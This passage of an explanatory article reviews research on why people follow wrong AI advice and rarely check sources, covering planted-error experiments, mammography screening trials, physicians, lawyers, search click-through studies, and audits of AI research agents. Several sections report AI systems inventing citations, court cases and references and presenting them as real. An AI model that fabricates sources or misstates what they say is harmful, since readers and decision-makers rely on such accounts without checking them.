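Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of who followed wrong advice. Among people who consulted the chatbot in the first experiment, those one standard deviation higher in trust had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer, while those one standard deviation higher on a two-minute intelligence test had about a quarter of the odds. People who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less often, but when they did, they were not reliably better at rejecting its mistakes. In the second experiment, trust again predicted who followed wrong advice, but intelligence and enjoyment of thinking did not. When the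 researchers combined the two experiments, all three traits were predictors.

### People who prefer human advice

The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes tested a version of the idea that distrust protects people from following wrong advice. Their three investment experiments, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, involved more than 1,250 people and real gains and losses.

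*Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026) describes experiments in which participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a person or an AI. Most chose a person. They then looked at an investment, decided how much to put in, and could change the amount after receiving advice from a randomly assigned human or AI. Participants took AI advice into account about as much as human advice. In one of the experiments, people who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human adviser, but AI advice influenced them no less.

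Because participants committed to an amount before they saw the advice, the researchers could measure how far it moved them. Musso (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, reports two experiments of this kind with 138 and 578 people, using a standard measure called the weight of advice:

weight = (final amount − first amount) ÷ (advised amount − first amount)

A weight of 0 means a person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average in the smaller experiment was 0.43. At that weight, someone who planned to invest £100 and received advice to invest £200 would invest £143. People can't partly adjust their answer in this way on a puzzle with one right answer, so the average is hard to compare with an 80% follow rate.

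The preference for human advisers in that experiment was mild, averaging 57 on a scale where 50 meant indifference. People with strong preferences did give more weight to the source they preferred. The results therefore show that a modest dislike of AI advice offers little protection, but strong objections may still make a difference.

Musso and Kappes's results also differ from Shaw and Nave's finding that trust predicts who follows a chatbot. One possible reason is that people cannot work out the right amount to invest as they can the answer to a puzzle, so even a sceptic has little basis for rejecting a particular recommendation. Musso and Kappes did not test whether the advice was good, so their experiments measure how much it influenced people, not how often people followed bad advice.

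Other research finds a stronger preference for human advice. A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found that people generally prefer human advice when they have to decide whether to act on it. A field experiment on investment advice, *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me*, suggests this preference may have little to do with accuracy, because much of the benefit of involving a human in an AI-based service came from making the advice more emotionally appealing.

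People may keep following an adviser even after seeing it make mistakes. In a virtual-reality study led by the University of California, Merced, nearly three in five participants followed a robot into simulated mortal danger after watching it lose its way and admit mistakes, according to the Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger*. Participants may have been more willing to follow because the danger wasn't real.

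### Does this happen in ordinary use?

The advisers in these experiments were wrong far more often than the systems people normally use. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong on about half of the puzzles, and the one in the film experiments was wrong almost every time. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the film questions, all three got the hardest one wrong but often got the others right. The experiments are therefore evidence of how people respond to wrong advice, not of how often AI misleads them in daily life.

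People who encounter few mistakes have less reason to look for them, so they could follow wrong advice more often in ordinary use than in the laboratory. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people give up saying "I don't know" to the same extent when advice is usually correct. However, participants probably came to these experiments with expectations formed by ordinary chatbots. If so, their behaviour resembles that of people whose usually reliable adviser has begun to fail.

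Following an adviser that is usually right can also be rational, and Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Suppose people consult a chatbot on 1,000 puzzles and it is right on 950 of them. At the rates in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people would reject 7.3% of its right answers and 20.2% of its wrong ones, or about 69 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Each right answer they rejected would lead to a mistake, because every puzzle has only one solution. Judging by the three experiments combined, they would find the right solution in about 7 of the 10 cases where they rejected a wrong answer. They would end up with about 888 right answers, compared with 950 if they had accepted every answer.

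If the chatbot were wrong half the time, people with the same habits would correct more mistakes than they introduced. The right amount of scepticism therefore depends on the adviser's reliability, which participants in these experiments did not know. The calculation assumes that people would keep rejecting answers at the same rates even if the chatbot improved, though they would probably reject fewer.

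Some evidence from real decisions suggests that relying on AI can help. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied American investors whose wealth-management platform introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. Investors who adopted it shifted 7.6 percentage points of their investment from individual stocks towards index funds. The expected return they gave up through poor diversification fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points among the least diversified. These are average effects, so some investors may still have followed bad recommendations.

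But even when deferring to the AI is rational, it does not make people better at filtering out wrong advice. A more reliable adviser makes fewer wrong recommendations, but people may still follow 80% or more of them. Accepting every recommendation is also a good policy only if all mistakes do roughly the same amount of harm.

Some people are willing to rely on AI advice even though they know it can be wrong. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 18-to-40-year-olds who invest or are considering it, as reported in International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*. While 73% acknowledged that AI can give inaccurate information and 86% understood the need to check its sources, 38% were happy to make an investment decision based solely on its output. The survey measured attitudes, and behaviour may differ.

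The experiments also leave out much of what can keep bad advice from causing harm. Participants spent a few minutes on questions worth a few cents, and nobody knows whether larger sums or a threat to their reputation would have made them much more careful. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help. Participants had no colleague to consult, second signature to obtain or trial order to inspect, so the rates at which they followed wrong advice overstate how often such advice leads to harm where these safeguards exist.

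The planted mistakes were also unusual, since they were either designed to be tempting or about details that few people remember. Mistakes in ordinary advice can be easier to spot, or harder, like the one about supplier B's certificate. The participants had no special training in the tasks, whereas many advisory agents serve experts, such as physicians.

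## Do trained professionals catch the errors that others miss?

Physicians have advantages over lay people in catching bad advice. Their knowledge may contradict it, and they are used to judging other people's opinions. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which clinicians tended to use an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while lay people were more likely to adopt the explanation as their own. But clinicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

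### Physicians trained to question AI

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, report a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary reference works and recommendations from GPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to the research digest NEJM Clinician.

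Three physicians who did not know which group a response came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group with sound advice and 73.3% in the group with partly faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with partly faulty advice.

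These averages understate the effect of the faulty advice because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If the percentages cover all six cases and both groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the second group put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with faulty advice. That would be a large drop from 90.5%, but most of the planted errors would still not have led to a wrong first diagnosis, partly because some physicians never looked at the advice.

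Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that every participant in the trial had taken the course, so nobody knows how untrained physicians would have done. The twenty hours of training may have reduced the harm, even though they did not prevent it.

### Automation bias or plain false information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that the result need not show automation bias, because false information ordinarily makes people's judgements worse. A physician would also do worse after reading a mislabelled blood test or a colleague's mistaken note. Automation bias would mean that the physicians trusted the advice because it came from a machine. The trial's registration, as Veeva reproduces it, treated a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias, so it did not separate this kind of trust from the ordinary effect of false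 information.

To separate them, researchers could give another group the same wrong recommendations under a human expert's name. If that group did just as badly, the AI label would not have contributed to the errors. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues had already run an experiment of this kind in *Do as AI say* (2021), with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice that was accurate for six and inaccurate for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the time it was labeled as coming from an AI and half the time from an experienced radiologist.

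Inaccurate advice lowered accuracy by similar amounts under both labels. Radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but this did not significantly change their diagnoses. The result supports Zwaan and colleagues' objection, though the experiment could have missed a small effect of the label.

The radiologists resisted roughly half of the wrong advice, and the other physicians somewhat less than 40% of it. Each radiologist received only two wrong recommendations, and Gaube and colleagues found that 28% were misled both times and 28% neither time. If every radiologist had a fifty-fifty chance of resisting each recommendation, chance alone would put about 25% in each group, so this split is weak evidence that some radiologists are gullible and others critical.

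Qazi and colleagues' trial also had no group working without advice, so it cannot show which mistakes physicians would have made anyway. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) addressed this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw the suggestions in only 140.

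When the AI was wrong, doctors' first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where they could see it and 19 of 47 (40%) where they could not. So most of the matches might have happened without any advice. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a rise of more than 30 percentage points. Seeing the advice raised the share of consultations in which the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three from 62% to 75%, after adjustment. Doctors in the comparison group had no reference works, which probably made the AI look more useful than it would in a normal surgery. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

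The best way to prevent wrong treatment depends on why physicians follow bad advice. If they trusted machines too much, warning them about machines could help, but if any plausible falsehood misleads them, they need better ways to check advice from every source. The reason also matters when a hospital replaces human advice with an AI's. If physicians follow both equally, the more accurate adviser will cause fewer mistakes, provided that they consult it in the same way. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians usually ask a colleague only after looking at a case themselves, whereas software may show its answer at the start.

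### What experience adds

In an older experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured how protection against wrong advice varies with experience. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing findings that helps determine the next step in care. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the AI, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

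| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience made a clear difference only when the suggestion was wrong. Even then, the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more than half the time. But there were only five of them, and as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the experiment did not include a comparison with radiologists reading without AI. It therefore cannot show how many of the wrong ratings the suggestions caused.

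*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study of brain scans, found that experience protected readers from the AI's errors. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% when they read without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings with or without it. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

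Experienced readers also seem vulnerable to omission errors, in which they miss a cancer because the AI didn't mark it. Unlike a false mark, a missing one doesn't show them where to look. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, studied ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They read the images without AI, then read them six weeks later with a commercial AI whose mistakes were real. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) on cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

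The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. Of the healthy women's images that the AI wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 21% without the AI and 39% with it. The AI scored each mark out of 100, so a low score may have reassured readers about something that had already worried them, though the study did not establish this.

Professionals may judge a case correctly and still follow wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists rated breast images alongside an AI's estimate of cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong but the trainees still identified the right BI-RADS category, they changed their plan for the patient to follow the estimate in 19.4% of cases.

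### AI in working screening programmes

The largest trial supports using AI in mammography screening, although these experiments might suggest that hospitals should avoid it. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women either to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read low-risk images and two read high-risk images, so the AI also determined how many radiologists checked each mammogram.

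Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, doctors correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Earlier results from the same trial, which Sánchez reviews, show that reading work fell by 44% with AI. Over the next two years, doctors diagnosed 82 cancers between screenings in the AI group and 93 in the group screened without AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse.

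The trial leaves some doubt about how much the extra detection helped patients. The groups were almost the same size, so similar numbers of women should have had cancer. But ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) counts 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, including those found in the two years after screening. The AI group had 76 more at screening and only 11 fewer afterwards. The difference of 65 could be partly or wholly due to chance. It could also include cancers that ordinary screening would have found in a later round, or slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, and it tested one AI system in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists.

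A German study shows more directly how radiologists respond to an AI's suggestions at work. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. The software displayed an alert when a radiologist judged an image unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, slightly under half. After further review, doctors recalled 541 of these women for more tests and found 204 cancers.

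Radiologists also sent 8,032 examinations for joint review although the AI had labelled them normal, and 20 of these turned out to show cancer. After adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the comparison depends on statistical corrections for that choice. The study's data do not yet show how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected were correct.

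### Why the experiments and the trials seem to disagree

In the formula for harm, e × w × (1 − s), a planted-error experiment estimates only w, the share of wrong recommendations that people follow. A trial of a deployed system measures the combined effect of how often the AI is wrong, what people do then, what other safeguards catch, and how much the correct advice helps. Radiologists can follow most of an AI's mistakes and still find more cancers with it if the mistakes are rare enough.

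The British readers' results can illustrate this. They found 32 percentage points fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. If the AI misses a share m of all cancers, then to break even, readers must find more of the cancers it flags by

32 × m ÷ (1 − m) percentage points

In the test set, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, so the required gain is about 17 points. If it missed one cancer in ten, a gain of less than 4 points would be enough. This assumes the 32-point loss stays the same when misses become rarer.

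That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Sánchez cautions against applying the figures from Dratsch and colleagues to practice, because the AI was simulated, its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's health depended on the answers. Radiologists may be more careful at work. But AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, warns that clinicians may grow less vigilant when an AI rarely errs, and so miss the few errors it makes. Long-term use could also erode the skills needed to spot them.

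A good trial result also applies only while the system performs as it did in the trial. Hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. As Sánchez recounts, a later check of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians who see one patient at a time cannot easily notice error rates like these. Planted-error experiments indicate how much people would protect against errors if a system that did well in trials began to fail.

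The gains in mammography may not carry over to advice that comes as a written argument. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases. Some physicians could use only ordinary reference works, and the others could also use GPT-4. Sánchez reports median scores of 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians gained little from an adviser that outperformed them on these cases, which may be a sign of underreliance. Nobody measured why, but the physicians may have prompted the model badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

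Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking explains the contrast with mammography. A radiologist can inspect a marked area in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results from the puzzles and film questions, where payment seemed to help people mainly when they could work out the answer.

### Lawyers and judges

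Looking up a citation is quick, but some lawyers still file invented court cases, so the effort of checking can't be the only reason errors get through. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) mentions a database of 1,598 cases in which AI-drafted submissions contained hallucinated sources. Some came from people representing themselves, so the figure is not a count of professional failures. The database also omits submissions whose authors found and removed the errors, so it can't show how often people fail to catch them.

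Judges have made similar mistakes. According to the R Street Institute, a US think tank, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings that contained nonexistent allegations, misstated case outcomes and made-up quotations. The judges had missed the errors in their own review, and the litigants caught them afterwards. Litigation gives each side a reason to look for mistakes in documents that go against it, but the purchasing manager who chose supplier B had no opponent to check the report.

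## Do readers check the sources behind AI summaries and reports?

Most people who read an AI's answer have no opponent looking for its mistakes. They usually have links to its sources, but the links can expose a mistake only if somebody opens them. Some of the best evidence on how often people open them comes from Google, which puts an AI-written summary above the ordinary results for some searches.

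*Google users are less likely to click on links*, a study by the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. They made 68,879 different searches in March 2025, 18% of which produced an AI summary. They clicked a link inside the summary in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one.

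The 1% figure may be slightly too low. The researchers inferred each action from the next page a person visited, and they recorded only the first three sources of each summary, so they counted opening a fourth source as leaving Google for another site. They also collected the search pages in April, so some people may have seen a different summary in March, or none.

Google objected that Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset that is not representative of Search traffic", according to the marketing publication PPC Land. It also said that it sends billions of clicks to websites every day and had seen no significant drop in total traffic. Both accounts could be true, because total clicks can hold steady if people search more often while a smaller share of searches leads to a click. Total traffic also doesn't show how often people open a summary's sources. Pew recruits its panel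 by postal address to make it as representative as possible, but people who agree to tracking may still differ from those who refuse.

Summaries also appear more often on some kinds of search, which might have led to fewer clicks even without a summary. A summary appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same data with a statistical model that accounts for each search's wording and each person's habits. For searches that were neither questions nor full sentences, people who saw a summary had about half the odds of clicking a result and 1.6 times the odds of ending their session. The difference in clicks was smaller for longer searches. For questions, the odds of ending the session were only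 about 1.2 times as high with a summary. These data are observational, so they cannot show that the summaries caused the differences.

People also varied in their tendency to click. In the model, someone one standard deviation above average had about five times the average person's odds of clicking, a larger difference than the one associated with a summary.

### Judging whether an answer is accurate

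Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. This task gave the students more reason to check sources than a casual lookup would, though the instructions did not mention references. The rates of checking were highest for ChatGPT, where students hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. Satisfaction mostly averaged more than 4 out of 5, even though the researchers had found some systems' references to be poor.

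Twelve students are a very small sample, and the systems date from July 2025. A student can also read the name of a source without touching it with the mouse. The students may have been able to judge the answers to some questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, from what they already knew.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports a larger experiment that used a browser extension to log the pages people opened. It gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer and links to its sources. Three of the six answers were wrong. Participants earned a small bonus for accuracy. They could also consult any other source, and a button opened a Google search for the question.

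On a typical question, about 55% of participants opened at least one page that was not an AI tool or AI summary. Most of the 199 participants did this either every time or never, with 82 opening such pages for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for only some. But when the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 gave answers that suggested they checked only under certain conditions.

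Links supplied by the chatbot made up 1% of the non-AI pages that participants opened. Those who checked almost always did their own search instead. Pew's 1% figure may therefore also undercount checking, because a person who doubts a summary and searches again is counted as continuing to use Google.

Participants were no more likely to open a non-AI page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They were more likely to open one if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, and much less likely if they generally trusted chatbots. Thinking the question was hard for a chatbot helped them reject wrong answers but also led them to reject right ones.

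Opening more web pages did not predict higher accuracy either. The choice of questions may explain this, because the researchers picked ones on which sources conflict and took each wrong answer from common misleading search results. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants. The elephant study came later but became more famous, and several sources wrongly call it the first, so someone looking to confirm the chatbot's answer could easily find support for it. Yazan and colleagues think that the chatbot's answer anchored the search and that people treated a single agreeing source as enough.

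Searching the web may help more when a mistake is less widespread. Yazan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kim and others in which people who searched the web agreed blindly with an AI less often and answered medical questions more accurately. But people with access to the AI still did worse overall than people without it.

Participants who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate, but this may reflect differences between people rather than an effect of the tools, since the same person did no better on questions where they used such tools more than usual. The association was also clear only when the first chatbot was right, so there is little sign that a second AI helped people catch mistakes. A second AI could even make people worse at catching them. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that people who received AI-written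 explanations to help them check AI-extracted data were less likely to detect errors.

The browser log is incomplete. Many people left the study when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed could have searched in another browser. The log also doesn't record what they read on the pages they opened.

### What citations do when nobody opens them

A citation can change what a reader believes even if the reader never opens it. Li and Aral (2025) tested this in *Human Trust in AI Search* with 4,927 participants representative of American adults. They read real Google AI summaries on subjects such as inflation, vaccines and gun control, and rated how accurate, believable and trustworthy the summaries were. Some participants saw reference links in the summaries and others did not.

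The links increased trust about as much when they were invented or broken as when they were valid. The effect was statistically significant for three of the nine questions, including the one on inflation, but not for those on vaccines or climate change. It was stronger among people without a college degree. Other features unrelated to accuracy also affected trust. For example, people trusted a summary more when a label said that most users had found it helpful, although the researchers had picked the percentage at random.

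But participants who saw the links also clicked more and spent longer on the results than those who saw the same summaries without links. Removing citations to avoid false reassurance would therefore also remove something that encourages readers to look more closely.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to web pages that a search engine had found using the answer's text. Others saw citations taken at random from other people's questions, so an answer about cooking might cite a page about football.

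Citations increased trust even when they were random, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations increased trust no more than one. Participants checked citations on only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had them, and a "check" was only moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. Average trust was 7.55 when people checked random citations and 7.73 for answers without citations. The difference was not significant, but the result suggests that a glance at the address was enough to remove the trust gained from an irrelevant citation.

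People who checked an answer's citations trusted the answer less. Ding and colleagues had predicted this on the theory that people monitor what they don't trust. But checking could also have lowered people's trust, if they saw a web address they didn't expect.

The two experiments had different results on whether bad citations are as persuasive as good ones. This may be because an invented reference can look appropriate, while a web address taken from a stranger's question often doesn't. If so, readers are less likely to be misled by obviously irrelevant sources than by ones that look right, which are the kind deep-research agents tend to produce. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns that these agents' working links to relevant pages may create a false sense of trust, because the links are more reliable than the factual claims they accompany.

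### The difference between a click and a check

To verify a claim, a reader who clicks on a source still has to find the relevant passage, decide whether it supports the claim, and consider whether the source is reliable. The purchasing manager could have opened the food-contact certificate and seen that it was genuine without noticing that it belonged to another company. The manager could also have verified the claim without clicking anything, by phoning supplier B and asking for its certificate.

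People may not even read all of the AI's text. PPC Land describes a study of 70 people by Kevin Indig and Eric van Buskirk. In the study, 88% expanded shortened Google summaries, but the median reader scrolled through only 30% of the text.

Studies that report how often people "check" are therefore measuring quite different things:

| Study | What counted | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Opening a source cited in the summary | About 1% of visits |
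| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicking a reference in ChatGPT | About 12% |
| Yazan and colleagues | Opening any page that was not an AI tool or summary | About 55% of answers |

The people and tasks also differed, so the table doesn't show how much of the variation comes from the definition.

Not clicking on a source can be harmless, because the reader may already know the answer or a mistake may not matter. Search engineers call it "good abandonment" when someone leaves a results page satisfied without clicking. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a test of a new ranking method in which a click-based measure got worse while predicted good abandonment improved. But a satisfied reader can still be wrong, as Shaw and Nave's confident chatbot users often were.

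Click rates limit how much protection sources can provide, though they cannot replace follow rates. Suppose readers check one answer in ten and are no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one, as in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. Even if every check exposed every mistake, readers' checks would still miss 90% of wrong answers. Catching those would depend on what readers already know or on later safeguards such as a trial order. Readers could catch more mistakes with the same number of checks if they could tell which answers to doubt.

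### Why researchers skip or postpone checks

Academic researchers have the training and the motive to check sources. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 of them, from PhD students to postdoctoral researchers, use chatbots for tasks they had already planned. The participants thought aloud for 30 minutes while they worked, then answered questions about what they had done.

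They often weighed the effort of checking against the benefit. Six noticed inaccuracies and ignored them. One saw that the chatbot had written GPT-4 where a paper had used GPT-4V, a related model, and decided the difference didn't matter. The same person did check where the paper's data came from, because the task depended on it. Another, looking for ideas for a research proposal, cared whether an idea was good, not where it came from. Skipping a check can be sensible in such cases.

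Six researchers took the riskier approach of putting off checking until they were ready to use the information in their own work. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that they may never reach that point, and that information people first accept as true can keep influencing their reasoning.

Researchers often checked an answer when it contradicted what they already knew. Those new to a topic, who most need the sources, had less to compare the answer with and often did not check at all. Familiar names or a successful check could also reassure people. One participant checked a quotation because earlier ones had been inaccurate, found that it was genuine, and accepted the next two without checking.

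When the researchers tried to check sources, the tools often made it difficult. Some links led to missing or unrelated pages. One participant asked three times for sources in a new area of research and received invented references in correct academic format. Others found that cited papers had relevant titles but did not support the claims. Chatbots also reworded what the sources said, which made the passages hard to find. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and got no results until they dropped the word "theory".

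An error can also lead someone to ignore a useful source. One participant rejected a paper because the tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review, which was not what they wanted, and they never found out about the mistake.

A study of sixteen people is too small to show how common any of this is, and thinking aloud reveals only the decisions that people are aware of. But in a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 13 of 75 researchers also said they cite papers suggested by AI without reading them. Peer reviewers may not catch the problem, since 23 of 30 said they do not check references thoroughly. If authors and reviewers each rely on the other to check a reference, it can get through without either having opened it.

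Knowing that AI makes mistakes is not enough to make people check. Nine of the 16 researchers said they did not trust language models but used them because they were useful. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) reports that people who get their news from chatbots know the answers are imperfect and still prefer them to opening individual stories. A more specific warning may have some effect. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), participants could spend tokens to check the sources of news articles, and they generally spent more when an article disclosed that AI had helped to write it.

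### Readers of long reports

Little research has looked directly at how people read deep-research reports. Most of the evidence above concerns answers of a few sentences. The median Google summary in Pew's data was 67 words long. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) examined research reports of 1,500 to 4,000 words, each with about 75 in-text citations.

The closest evidence on readers comes from *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), which surveyed 63 people after a short session with an AI system for reviewing scientific literature. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how far they trusted its summaries and reports without further human checking. Twenty-two chose 4 or 5, 22 chose 3, and 19 chose 1 or 2. These are stated attitudes, and someone who says they trust a report may still check it before making an important decision.

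Readers of long reports might check more than people who use a search engine, because they have usually asked for the report for a purpose and more may depend on it. But they also have far more to check. Suppose a report has 75 citations, three of which do not support their claims, and a reader checks ten at random. The chance of missing all three is

(65 × 64 × 63) ÷ (75 × 74 × 73) ≈ 0.65

The reader has about a 35% chance of finding at least one bad citation, or 13% if the report contains only one. Random checks like those Bostrom suggested can show that a report is generally unreliable, but they are unlikely to catch a single mistake.

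A reader can improve these odds by first checking the claims that the decision depends on. The purchasing manager could have ignored most of the fourteen pages and checked only the facts that put supplier B first, including the certificate.

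## How reliable are AI research reports, and what happens when faulty ones are used?

A spot check is more likely to find a fault when a report contains more of them. A citation can fail because the page doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the claim. A report with perfect citations can still mislead by leaving out something that the reader's decision depends on. Researchers measure these three faults separately, and software can detect a nonexistent page far more easily than an omission.

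### Pages that do not exist

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) examined the web addresses that ten AI systems cited in answer to 100 research questions. A program requested each page and, if it didn't open, looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. If there was no copy there either, the address counted as invented.

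By this measure, the systems invented between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited. Google's deep-research agent, then running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate. It cited about 113 addresses per report, so a typical report had about 15 that apparently never existed. OpenAI's deep-research agent invented 3.5% of its addresses. Another 6.6% failed to open but had once led to real pages.

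Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, which is debatable. The archive doesn't hold every page, and a real page that it never copied would count as invented if it later disappeared.

Most of these systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones seem to do better. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. It also tested more recent models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In both the donated conversations and the tests, only 1–2% of the cited web addresses were invented. But these were chat answers with a handful of citations each, so the improvement may partly reflect an easier task.

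The risk is much greater when a model writes references from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search. Among the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of responses cited a paper that doesn't exist. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) instead had models choose from a list of records, and at most 1.2% of any model's citations were missing from the list. Someone who asks a chatbot for sources therefore needs to know whether it searched for them.

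Software can remove most invented links before anyone reads the report. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works, and let them correct their own answers. The share of links that failed to open fell from 16% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two models. The tool couldn't classify 10–20% of links, mostly because websites block automated visitors. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links it had already flagged.

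### Pages that do not support the claim

A working link can still lead to a page that contradicts the report. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes an AI-written investment report that said Britain's competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The report cited the authority's own page, which gives the date as 3 November. Across the financial reports in that study, 10–20% of claims could not be verified from their citations. One such claim gave the correct price for a company takeover but cited a page that had never existed.

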